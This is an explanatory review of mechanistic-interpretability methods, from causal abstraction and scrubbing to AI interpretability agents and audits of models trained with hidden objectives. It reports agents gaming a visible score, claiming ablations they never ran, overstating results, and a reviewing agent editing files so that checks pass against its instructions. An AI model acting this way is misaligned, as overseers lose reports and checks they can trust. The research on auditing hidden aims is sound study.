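Geiger and colleagues turned the swap from the adding example into a general procedure. The researcher first writes the explanation as a small causal model, a set of named variables and the rules that connect them. For the adding network, the model might compute S = x + y and then output S + z. The next step is to propose which part of the network corresponds to each variable. The researcher then makes the same swap in the causal model and in the network, for many pairs of inputs, and compares the outputs. The measure is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

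IIA = (swaps after which the two outputs agree) / (all swaps tried)

A network can answer every input correctly and still have an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) below 100%. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a small network that answers correctly on all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs, but uses a different solution from the one in the explanation. There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables to swap, which makes 32 swaps. In six of them the network's output differs from the causal model's, so the IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%.

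Finding the part of the network that matches a variable in the explanation is the laborious step because, as Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes, the number of possible correspondences is astronomically large. A variable may also lie along a group of directions that cut across many neurons. Distributed alignment search therefore trains a rotation of the activations to find directions along which swapping activations has the predicted effects. Because the search selects directions that pass the test, a good score afterwards is weaker evidence than it would be for directions chosen in advance.

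In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) carried out the adding experiment on a real model, GPT-2 small, which they trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. They then searched each of its 12 layers for 256 directions that could represent a given variable. Up to layer 4, they could locate each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, only the sum of all three remained. In the layers between, the sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the other partial sums, but no partial sum fitted every swap. The network apparently represents different quantities for different inputs, so Pîslar and colleagues propose explanations that apply different causal models to different inputs and leave some inputs unexplained.

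Their results also show that an IIA of 100% can mislead. The hypothesis "these directions hold the sum of all three numbers" scored 100% in every layer, including early layers where the network had not yet added anything. It did so because the 256 directions could hold everything the output depended on, and swapping three separate numbers together has the same effect on the output as swapping their sum.

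### Causal scrubbing

An explanation also implies which differences between inputs should not matter. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research developed, replaces activations in every way that the explanation allows and measures how much of the network's performance is left. Suppose the explanation of the adding network is that component A holds the sum of the first two numbers, component B holds the third, and nothing else matters. For the input 1, 2, 3, scrubbing would make these replacements all at once:

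1. A gets its activation from a random input whose first two numbers also add up to 3, such as 2, 1, 9.
2. B gets its activation from a random input that also ends in 3, such as 7, 4, 3.
3. Every other component gets its activation from any random input, such as 5, 8, 1.

If the explanation is right, the output is still 6. If A holds only the first number and some other component supplies the second, the network adds 2, 8 and 3 and outputs 13. The full algorithm works backwards from the output and makes similar replacements in the parts that feed A and B, so a more detailed explanation is tested with more replacements.

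The result is the percentage of performance recovered. In Redwood's study of a small model that checks whether parentheses balance, 100% is the model's normal loss and 0% is its loss when measured against randomly shuffled answers. An explanation of which heads pass on which checks recovered 84% to 88%, depending on the details included, but the most complete version recovered 72%. Redwood also tested induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. The usual simple explanation recovered only 35%. Adding several more pathways raised this to 86%.

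Scrubbing can only use inputs from the dataset, so it cannot distinguish two properties that always occur together there. An incomplete explanation can also score well. In the name task, some heads make the correct name less likely. An explanation that omits these heads may recover a lot of performance because scrubbing removes their effect.

The percentages are also hard to interpret, as one of Redwood's researchers later admitted. A missing 14% might come from slight inaccuracies throughout the explanation or from a mechanism it leaves out. In a comment on the post, its co-author Buck Shlegeris still calls the measure the most reasonable one by a large margin. But he believes nobody has ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model that was not a toy, and he says the results helped persuade his team to give up interpretability. A colleague replied that explanations of some very small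 models, including one that does modular arithmetic, had held up well under scrubbing. Both could be right, since those small models were built for a single simple task.

### What a passed test supports

If every swap in the adding network gives the predicted output, that is good evidence that the component carries information about the first two numbers and that, on the inputs tried, later parts use it as described in the explanation.

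An explanation that passes a causal test on some inputs may not hold on others. Munigety found that patching a single attention head closed the whole gap between a run with the wrong names and a run with the right ones, and 96% of the gap when the prompts were reworded. The name features still responded to the same names on reworded prompts, but their effect on the output was much weaker. The study is by an independent researcher and covers one task in one small model, but it shows that a causal test can need repeating on new inputs even when the component's activations look unchanged. Only a proof from the weights could cover every input of a given kind.

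Even on the inputs tried, a good score may not mean the explanation is correct. The score may depend on how the researcher ablated the network, the intervention itself may have created the effect, and a different explanation might pass the same test.

### Scores that depend on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that anyone testing a circuit has to make, including whether to ablate whole components or single connections, what to replace them with, and at which tokens. They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

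When they varied these choices for the name circuit, its faithfulness changed considerably. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation. When they ablated connections instead of whole heads, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full network's does. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating heads, so they did not quite test the circuit they had described.

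Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task a circuit must perform. Wang and colleagues replaced activations outside the circuit with averages over similar sentences containing three different names. These averages preserve the sentence's grammar, including that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to supply the right name. If they had set those activations to zero, the circuit would also have had to work out the grammar. Neither choice is wrong, but a claim like "this circuit is 90% faithful" is unclear unless readers know what replaced the activations outside the circuit.

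### Dormant pathways

When researchers patch a direction within a component instead of the whole component, as in distributed alignment search, the patch can produce the predicted output by activating a pathway the network does not normally use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistical habits, credits this finding to Makelov and colleagues (2023).

A variation on the adding network shows how this can happen. Suppose a component has two neurons. The first always equals the sum of the first two numbers, but no later part uses it. The second is always 0, although a later part would add twice its value to the output if it ever changed. The network computes the real sum elsewhere. A researcher patches the direction that combines the two neurons equally, taking the activation from 4, 5, 6 and inserting it into the run on 1, 2, 3:

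| | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run on 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Normal run on 4, 5, 6 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| 1, 2, 3 with the direction patched | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| 1, 2, 3 with the whole component patched | 9 | 0 | 6 |

The first neuron should rise by 6, but the patch spreads this change over both neurons, so each rises by 3. The second neuron then adds 6 to the output. The result is 12, as the explanation predicts, even though the component plays no part in the network's normal calculation.

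In a published reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that the definition of such an illusion also covers explanations most people would consider good. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The reply is a reason not to dismiss every result from patched directions, but the problem in the example remains. Two checks would expose it. One is to patch the whole component, which leaves the output at 6. The other is to compare the second neuron's value with its values in normal runs, where it never takes that value.

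### Several circuits for one behaviour

A network may have two mechanisms that are each enough to produce a behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. The input is 0 or 1, two components A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Setting either component to 0 leaves the output correct on both inputs, because the other still copies the input. A alone, B alone, and both together are therefore all perfectly faithful circuits.

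Requiring a circuit to be minimal rules out the one with both components, which is the only correct one. Neither this requirement nor any general preference for simplicity can distinguish between the other two, because A and B are interchangeable. A different intervention shows that both are wrong. When the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Testing for completeness would also reveal the mistake, because removing A disables the circuit with only A but not the network.

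The right intervention was easy to choose here because the mechanism was known. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are a real case of the same problem, and researchers noticed them only because they ablated the name mover heads. In a large model, spare mechanisms may operate only in some contexts, so nobody knows beforehand which interventions would reveal them.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) investigated how common such ambiguity is by searching exhaustively for explanations of very small networks. They found many incompatible explanations that passed the same tests, both when they looked for circuits first and when they started from a candidate algorithm. Many remained after they selected for faithfulness and minimality. Incompatible explanations could also both have a high IIA. Nobody can search large models this thoroughly, so the extent of the problem in them is unknown. But larger networks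 contain far more possible circuits, and researchers who find one that passes usually don't look for another.

### Explanations of random networks

The salmon in the paper's title comes from a 2009 neuroscience study. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and analysed the scans with methods common at the time. The analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had run a very large number of comparisons without correcting for chance.

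*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists similar results for most methods of explaining neural networks, including Heap and colleagues' finding that features of random networks can get description scores similar to those for features of trained networks. Methods that use interventions are also affected. Méloux and colleagues found circuits in random networks, and Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that existing causal-abstraction methods can, in general, produce explanations of random networks.

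The paper also reports experiments with probes, simple classifiers that predict some property of a text from a network's activations. It compared probes on a trained network with probes on 100 copies whose weights were random:

- For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT did much better than guessing. None did significantly better than probes on the random copies, although the later layers came closer to doing so.
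- For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.
- For the location of places, the vectors for the words in each name already explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates before any layer of Pythia-160M had processed them. Random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did better, and by the last layers the difference was clear.

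The sentiment result means that a successful probe is poor evidence that BERT's trained layers computed the sentiment. The activations can still contain information about sentiment, since even random layers pass on traces of revealing words such as "terrible".

### Treating an explanation as an estimate

The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which behaviour they want to explain, what form an explanation may take, which questions about the network it must answer and how they will measure its errors. They would then report the remaining error and how much the result varies with the choice of data and settings. For example, an IIA of 90% from 100 independent swaps has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, but researchers usually publish only the 90%.

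They would also test the explanation against a null hypothesis, for example that a network with random weights would yield an equally good one. To run such a test on a circuit, a researcher would proceed as follows:

1. Fix the whole procedure in advance, including the search for the circuit, its maximum size and the ablation used to score it.
2. Apply the procedure to the trained network and record the score.
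3. Make a number of copies, B, with the same architecture and random weights.
4. Repeat the entire procedure on each copy, with a new search each time.
5. Calculate the p-value, which is small if random networks rarely do as well:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 copies matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If three copies match it, p is 4/21, or about 0.19, and the score is weak evidence that training produced the circuit. The new search in step 4 is essential because the trained network's own circuit would probably do badly in a random copy, and that wouldn't show whether the search can find a good-looking circuit in any network.

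Fully random weights are only one comparison. If the researcher keeps the trained word vectors and randomises the layers after them, as in the experiment on places, the test shows whether those layers add anything. Randomising one block, or using a checkpoint from early in training, makes the test more specific. Many of these comparisons take little compute because they require no new training, though repeating a long circuit search 20 times could still take a lot.

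A small p-value means that random networks rarely yield equally good explanations, but it does not rule out rival explanations of the trained network. In the example with two copying components, the circuit with only A and the circuit with only B have the same faithfulness, so both would get the same p-value. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that the evidence cannot distinguish. In the example, a researcher who had tested only faithfulness should report that A alone, B alone or both together could be responsible, then test further by setting A to 1 on an input of 0.

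## Letting AI agents run the experiments

A poorly chosen experiment can fail to show that an explanation is wrong, as the first swap in the adding network did. An interpretability agent is a language model that chooses the experiments itself. It has tools for running the target network, recording activations and intervening on them, and it uses each result to decide what to try next. It can therefore detect that its first explanation is wrong, which a model that summarises a fixed set of passages cannot do. The evidence that this leads to better explanations is mixed.

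### From one result to the next experiment

Suppose an agent has to explain the neuron that fires on four-digit numbers, and it starts with passages in which the neuron fires on years. One round of its work might go like this:

1. The agent reads the results so far. Every activation is on a year.
2. It writes down several hypotheses that fit: the neuron fires on years, on four-digit numbers, or on any four digits in a row, even inside a longer number.
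3. It picks a tool and some inputs on which these hypotheses disagree. Recording activations on the part number 4417 and on a telephone number would do.
4. It runs the network. The neuron fires on the part number but not on the telephone number.
5. It drops the first and third hypotheses and looks for ways in which the second could still be wrong.

The agent repeats these steps until no plausible rival hypothesis is left or its budget runs out. The third step matters most, because if the agent had tested ten more years instead, all three hypotheses would have passed.

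The approach goes back to MAIA, a "multimodal automated interpretability agent" that Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues presented in 2024. MAIA studied neurons in image models by generating and editing pictures. For example, if a neuron is active on photographs of dogs on grass, such an agent can remove the dog and check whether the neuron stays active. Haklay and colleagues credit MAIA's developers with showing that an agent can design its own experiments.

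### Several rounds against a single pass

Researchers have since built agents that refine descriptions of neurons and features in language models. *SAGE* (2025) tests and revises several explanations of a feature over many turns, and *NeuronScope* uses real activations to correct its descriptions. *Multi-shot AutoInterp*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR conference, focused on sparse-autoencoder features that are hard to explain. Its agents tested each feature on new text, and their final descriptions predicted activations 7.7% more accurately than those from existing methods. One feature seemed opaque to the researchers until an agent proposed that it marks conceptual parallelism. The researchers suspect that many supposedly uninterpretable features just take more than one attempt to explain.

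*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports a larger comparison. Its agent takes a description of a feature, writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, and runs the target model on all 24. It then grades the description on seven measures, including versions of detection and fuzzing, and proposes a revision to improve the weakest scores. If two quite different descriptions score about equally well, it reports both.

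Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tested the agent on features of Google's Gemma-2 models. For each feature, a language model wrote one description in a single pass and then up to four refined ones. A refined description ranked first for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet, though the Claude result covers only 60 features.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The single-pass description was compared with as many as four refined ones. If all five were equally good, one of the refined ones would come first 80% of the time by chance. Two of the three results are close to 80%, and the result for GPT-4o mini is well below it. The agent also wrote new test texts for each description, so a narrow description may have had an easier test.

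Individual cases are better evidence for refinement. The single-pass description of one feature was about expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting, but all four refined descriptions mentioned informal French, which was the main thing that activated the feature. For another feature, descriptions as different as "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research" were still candidates at the end, and the agent flagged the feature as having more than one meaning.

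Parkhamchuk and Payne also built an agent to describe features, but it did not beat Delphi's single-pass descriptions. On 27 features of Gemma-2-2B, the agent's descriptions averaged 81.6% over three scores, compared with 83.8% for Delphi's. The agent did correct some of Delphi's mistakes. For example, Delphi described one feature as responding to the preposition "on", but the agent found that it responds to nouns related to television.

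The agent could see its own score while it worked, and it often tried to raise the score rather than improve the explanation. In one run, it tested four theories over five rounds and then reworded its answer 45 times to raise its score by 2%. It had a steering tool for identifying features that mainly affect the output, but seldom used it because steering results could not raise the score. A simple script that tried several styles of description and kept the best-scoring one beat both the agent and Delphi. To find out whether an agent's experiments improve its explanations, researchers should therefore grade it on a measure it cannot see.

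Agents are also expensive. Parkhamchuk and Payne paid $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. At those prices, describing all 16 million features in the GPT-4 dictionary would cost about $6 million to $27 million.

### Six published circuits

Haklay and colleagues gave an agent the harder job of explaining the parts of a circuit. They checked whether it would reach the same conclusions as six circuit analyses that people had already published. The circuits included the year and name circuits in GPT-2 small, and the largest was a set of 64 attention heads in Llama-7B that track which object is in which box. The researchers told the agent which components belonged to each circuit, so it only had to work out what those components did.

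The agent was Claude Opus 4.1 with 20 example prompts, a helper function that numbers the tokens in a prompt, and three tools:

- The logit lens converts an activation partway through the network into probabilities for the next token.
- Activation patching uses pairs of prompts that the agent writes or picks from the examples.
- Attention patterns show which earlier tokens a head attends to.

After each set of results, the agent wrote three to five hypotheses and chose its next experiments. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component, for a total of 6,382 calls. Claude then grouped the components by function without running more experiments.

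For comparison, Haklay and colleagues built a one-shot system, in which Claude described each component in one pass from the results of all three tools on ten prompts. The patches came from randomly chosen prompts.

They compared both systems with the published analyses on three measures. The first is the share of components that GPT-5 matched correctly when it read each component's description and picked the closest one in the original paper. The second is the same, but for descriptions of whole groups. The third compares only how the components are grouped. Suppose a paper puts heads A, B and C in one group and D and E in another, and the agent puts C with D and E instead. When the groups are paired up in the best way, four of the five heads are in the right place, so the score is 80%.

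Both systems scored fairly well but didn't consistently match the human analyses, and the agent didn't consistently outperform the one-shot system. Perhaps the agent gained little from designing experiments because the one-shot system already had results from every tool. The measures also had faults that could have hidden a real difference between the systems.

### What agreement with a paper can hide

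When an agent is graded against a published analysis that is wrong or incomplete, it loses marks for reporting what it finds. This happened with the "previous-token head" in Pythia-160M. The agent's experiments did not consistently show the expected pattern, so Haklay and colleagues checked and found the pattern in only 42% of cases. Several heads in the box-tracking circuit also behaved differently from their published description on some inputs.

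Comparing conclusions also doesn't measure how an agent reached them. While studying the name circuit, the agent asked whether a head would work with entities that are not people, and tested this with the prompt "The company and the client discussed terms. The company sent a proposal to". The one-shot system could not run such a test. If both systems reach the same description, they get the same score, even though only the agent has checked it beyond the original prompts.

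The agent may also have seen the answer during training. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the name circuit, it listed specific heads by layer and number and gave their functions, without running any experiment. GPT-5, the judge, could also recall the circuit. Claude's recall was easy to miss because in its analysis it never mentioned recognising the circuit, seldom used the original paper's terms and still made mistakes. For the box-tracking task, Claude did not claim to know the published findings but could guess an algorithm much like the one in the paper.

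To see whether Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted its experimental results on the name circuit. They mixed each real result with a randomly shuffled version:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

For example, if the logit lens gives a name a probability of 0.60 and the shuffled version gives it 0.02, then at α = 0.7 Claude receives 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 0.19. Both systems got much worse once α exceeded 0.7, so they must have been using the results. If Claude had been answering purely from memory, the corruption would have made little difference.

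Below that level, their performance hardly changed. They may have recognised the pattern despite the noise, or filled the gaps from memory. The test cannot rule out that memory also helped when the data were clean, because a model that knows the published answer might abandon it only when the evidence clearly contradicts it.

### Swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues also devised a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. They did this separately for the two parts of a head, the weights that decide where it attends (KQ) and those that decide what it copies from there (OV). They measured the change in the predicted probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 if two distributions are identical. The distance between two heads is then:

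distance = ½ × (√JSD after swapping KQ + √JSD after swapping OV)

They calculated this for every pair of heads in a circuit, using 40 prompts per task. A silhouette score then shows how well a proposed grouping fits the distances. For a single head it is:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the head's average distance to the other heads in its group, and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. A head with a = 0.2 and b = 0.3 scores 0.33. The average over all heads lies between −1 and 1, and a negative value means heads tend to be closer to another group than to their own.

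| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, mean (best run) | One-shot, mean (best run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) |
| Names, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) |

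Both systems did better than random grouping on every task, and again neither was clearly ahead of the other. Their results varied a lot from run to run. On the acronym task, the best runs scored nearly twice as high as the published grouping. On every task except the Pythia one, groupings closer to the published ones tended to score higher, so a researcher who has run an agent several times could use the scores to choose the best grouping.

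But even the published groups score low, and almost zero for coloured objects. One possible reason is that two heads can do the same job on differently encoded inputs, in which case swapping their weights would disrupt the model anyway. The test also doesn't check the descriptions, so an agent could group the heads perfectly and be wrong about what every group does.

### Circuits that are hard to recall

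In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) made recall much less likely. The agents had to explain 84 small transformers, with 163 components in total, that other researchers had built to contain known circuits. The benchmark leaves out the name task because it is well known. In one of the networks, the output at each position is the share of letters so far that are "x", so c, x, a gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. An MLP in the first layer marks each "x", and an attention head in the second averages the marks. The agent receives a few inputs and outputs and the location of both components, and has to work out their roles and the overall task.

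The agent HyVE, short for "hypothesize, validate, explain", studies one component at a time. It writes and runs code to observe the component, then proposes a hypothesis. Next, it plans and runs an intervention that could refute the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is refuted, it goes back into the agent's prompt, and the agent may try another, up to three per component.

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models, two of which, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also graded the descriptions. Khan and colleagues kept the lower grade for each description, so a description scored well only if both models graded it highly. This also reduced the effect of any bias a model had towards its own answers.

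| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role label, out of five | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions, 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Soundness of planned tests, 0 to 2 | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
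| Correct description of the task, no validation stage | 60% | 65% | 69% | 24% |

The role labels are the easiest part to get right. An agent that gave every component the most common label, "mapper", would be right 44% of the time. Descriptions of what a component does in its particular network were much less accurate.

To find out where the agents went wrong, people graded each stage of their work on 17 components. The hypotheses from GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini nearly always followed from the observations, averaging 1.94 out of 2. The tests they planned were worse. For example, one hypothesis about a network that detects spam words was that an MLP combines information from earlier tokens. The agent planned to disrupt the MLP and see whether performance dropped, which would happen whether or not the MLP used earlier tokens. Good plans also often failed because the code did not run. GPT-5.4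 planned the soundest tests but had the most trouble executing them, often because of mistakes such as arrays of the wrong shape.

Khan and colleagues conclude that validation is the main obstacle. Their evidence supports this when the stages are compared with each other, but the grade for hypotheses measured only whether they followed from the observations, which a false hypothesis can also do. Removing the validation stage lowered task accuracy by 1 to 14 percentage points (last row of the table). Removing the observation stage lowered Claude's accuracy more, from 75% to 57%.

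An agent can also describe the task correctly without looking inside the network. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, which used the same Claude model as HyVE but not its fixed stages. Both described the tasks with 77% accuracy. Yet Claude Code ran an intervention on only 15 of the circuits. On 12 it relied on observation alone, and on the other four it inferred the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. An accurate task description is therefore poor evidence that an agent has found the mechanism.

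The ranking changed on a naturally trained model. Khan and colleagues applied HyVE to a ten-component circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers, and three people graded the descriptions. Claude got eight right and two partly right, and GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the artificial networks, got one right and seven wrong. It often concluded that a component caused the answer because the logit lens showed the answer in the component's output, even though interventions showed that the component had little effect. This is only one circuit, but it suggests that success on artificial networks may not carry over to naturally trained ones.

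### Finding a feature for a concept

An auditor may start with a concept and need to find the component that represents it. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on this problem in Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google chat model. Each of the 20 tasks names a layer of the model and a concept, such as Portuguese text, tax filing or clinical symptoms. The agent has to choose which of the layer's 131,072 sparse-autoencoder features represents the concept. It can submit up to 64 of its own texts at a time and see which features they activate.

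The benchmark compares the agent's choice with a reference feature that experts selected, mostly through Neuronpedia's data, and grades it in three ways:

rank = 100 × 2r′ / (r + r′)

activation = 100 × (2 × AUC − 1)

steering = 100 × (T − T₀) / 4

In the first formula, r is the feature's average position when all features are ordered by how strongly they respond to texts with the concept, and r′ is the same for the reference. The activation score measures how well the feature separates those texts from others, including near misses such as English sentences about Portugal. For steering, T is a judge's rating, from 0 to 4, of how strongly the concept appears in the model's replies when the feature's direction is added. T₀ is the higher of the ratings without steering and with a random direction. Activation and steering scores cannot go below 0.

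| Who chose the feature | Rank | Activation | Steering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (reference) | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

The agents were good at finding features that respond to the concept but bad at finding features that make the model produce it. Part of this gap may come from the choice of reference features. Some were public presets for steering, so people had already picked them for their ability to make the model produce the concept.

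Many failures came from misreading results. Claude Opus 5 ran a sensible test with matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English. The feature it submitted had a higher activation on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81), so the test had already shown that the choice was wrong. On the clinical-symptoms task, GLM-5.2's feature had an activation of 70.25 on a medical history that contained no symptoms, and GLM-5.2 dismissed this in its report as negligible.

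The same agents could also reason well. When Opus 5 was looking for a feature for cats, one candidate responded strongly to sentences about them. Opus 5 then tried "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter". The candidate responded to those too, so Opus 5 concluded that it detected the letters "cat" and rejected it. Testing more features did not reliably improve results. Kimi K3 had the best average with only 32 features tested per task, compared with 80 for Opus 5.

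### Checking the agents' research

None of these benchmarks can grade an agent that investigates something new, because there is no published analysis, built-in circuit or reference feature to compare its findings with. Someone has to check the research itself. In a conference talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan (2025) argued that the bottleneck is now reviewing and trusting experiments rather than running them.

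His group built MechEvalAgent, an agent based on Claude Code that reviews interpretability research by running its code. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, describe three checks:

- Coherence: does the code carry out the plan, and do the results support the conclusions?
- Reproducibility: does the code run, and does a fresh attempt that has not seen the report get the same results?
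- Generalisability: do the findings hold for another model, new data or a related task?

The evaluation covered 30 projects. In ten, an AI agent replicated a published study. In another ten, it explored an open question, and human researchers carried out the remaining ten. Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. Strict grading partly explains these rates. Each check ran three times and counted as failed if any run failed it, and some of the errors were ones the research agent later fixed.

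The individual failures are more informative. One agent reported that its results "strongly" supported a circuit for the name task, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning it slightly favoured the wrong name. Another claimed to have found an important circuit, but ablating it had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components. A third reported a correlation of 0.66 for its acronym circuit without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. The correlation on the full dataset was higher, at 0.72.

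According to a blog post on the project, *MechEvalAgent*, agents claimed to have run ablation studies when their code contained none, and presented checks that involved no intervention as causal validation. In his talk, Tan described a "validation" step that only checked whether a component was on the agent's own list. A reader of the final report could not have noticed these problems, because the report described a sound method.

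Projects by human researchers had similar problems. One published project on removing concepts from language models lacked the code for two of the experiments in its paper, and another included a notebook file that would not open.

To test the reviewer, three of the paper's authors went through the projects with the same checklists, one person per project. They agreed with MechEvalAgent on more than 80% of the checks. It found 67 of the 87 problems they had found and reported another 51 that they had not found. They rated its reviews above 4.7 out of 5, but no independent reviewer confirmed the extra problems. Versions of MechEvalAgent that could not run the code, whether or not they could read it, agreed with people only about 45% of the time.

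People still caught 20 problems that MechEvalAgent missed. In one, an agent reported a neuron's effect as an average over a set of tasks, when the number came from the translation task alone. MechEvalAgent also had some of the faults it was meant to detect. In early runs, it sometimes edited a project's files to make a check pass, although its instructions forbade this, and sometimes altered code it was supposed to rerun unchanged. Bai and colleagues responded by restricting its access to the files and tracking every change.

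## Testing explainers where the right answer is known

Researchers can measure how reliable an explainer is by giving it problems with known answers. Published analyses make poor answer keys because they may be wrong and the explainer may have been trained on them. Researchers have therefore created their own ground truth, in cases ranging from short functions to ordinary language models. The more a case resembles a naturally trained network, the less anyone knows for certain about how it works.

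### Mechanisms built to order

FIND, a benchmark by Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), consists of functions that imitate network components, each with a written description. The explainer, an AI agent, can't see the code, so it chooses inputs, looks at the outputs and describes what the function does. Suppose a function doubles its input, except between 40 and 45, where it returns 0. An agent that tries only 1, 10 and 100 will report that the function doubles numbers. Agents on FIND often made this kind of mistake, capturing a function's overall behaviour but missing local details. The right answer is certain for every input, but the test leaves out much of the work of explaining a network, such as finding out which components matter.

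Tracr, a compiler that Lindner, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind released in 2023, turns a program into the weights of a transformer. The small network that reports what share of the letters so far are "x" runs a program of this kind. Since every weight comes from the program, researchers know each step of the computation and where it happens. But compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones. Each variable in the program gets its own directions in the residual stream, so an explainer that does well on compiled networks may rely on a separation that trained networks lack.

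InterpBench (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) gets closer to natural weights by training networks to contain a given circuit. During training, the software swaps activations between inputs, as in the adding example, and adjusts the weights until the network responds as the intended circuit would. It also penalises any influence from components outside the circuit. Khan and colleagues tested HyVE on 84 transformers that also contained known circuits. In such a network, researchers know which component holds which variable, as far as swaps can show, but not how the component computes it.

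### Models with a planted aim

Researchers can also train an ordinary language model to have an unusual behaviour or a hidden aim, then see whether an auditor finds it. They know what the training rewarded and can measure how the model behaves, but they usually do not know what mechanism the training produced. A model trained to recommend one brand of car might have learned a preference for the brand or a habit of naming whichever car its training examples praised most, and counting its recommendations would not show which.

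Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tried to give a model an aim rather than a set of habits. The model first learned from documents about supposed flaws in reward models, then practised exploiting some of these flaws. It went on to exploit flaws it had only read about, which is good evidence for a general aim of pleasing reward models. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the aim. Three found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, probing the model's behaviour and searching its training data. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find it. The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so their success doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists an open-source replication of the model, so outside groups can attempt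 a similar audit.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave the same task to AI agents. An agent that ran a single investigation found the hidden aim in 13% of runs, and one that combined the results of many parallel investigations found it in 42%. A different agent, which mainly tried many prompts, found seven of ten other planted behaviours. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later reported that agents with natural language autoencoders did better than agents without them at auditing a model with a similar aim.

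*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) broadened the comparison with 56 models and 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country. The models do not reveal these behaviours when asked. An investigator agent audited them with different sets of tools, and some tools that worked well by themselves did little to improve the agent's audits. The most useful tools had another model write varied prompts for the target model, which requires no access to the target's activations. The agent also found behaviours more easily when the target had learned them from documents rather than demonstrations, so the success rate in an auditing game depends partly on how the model learned the behaviour.

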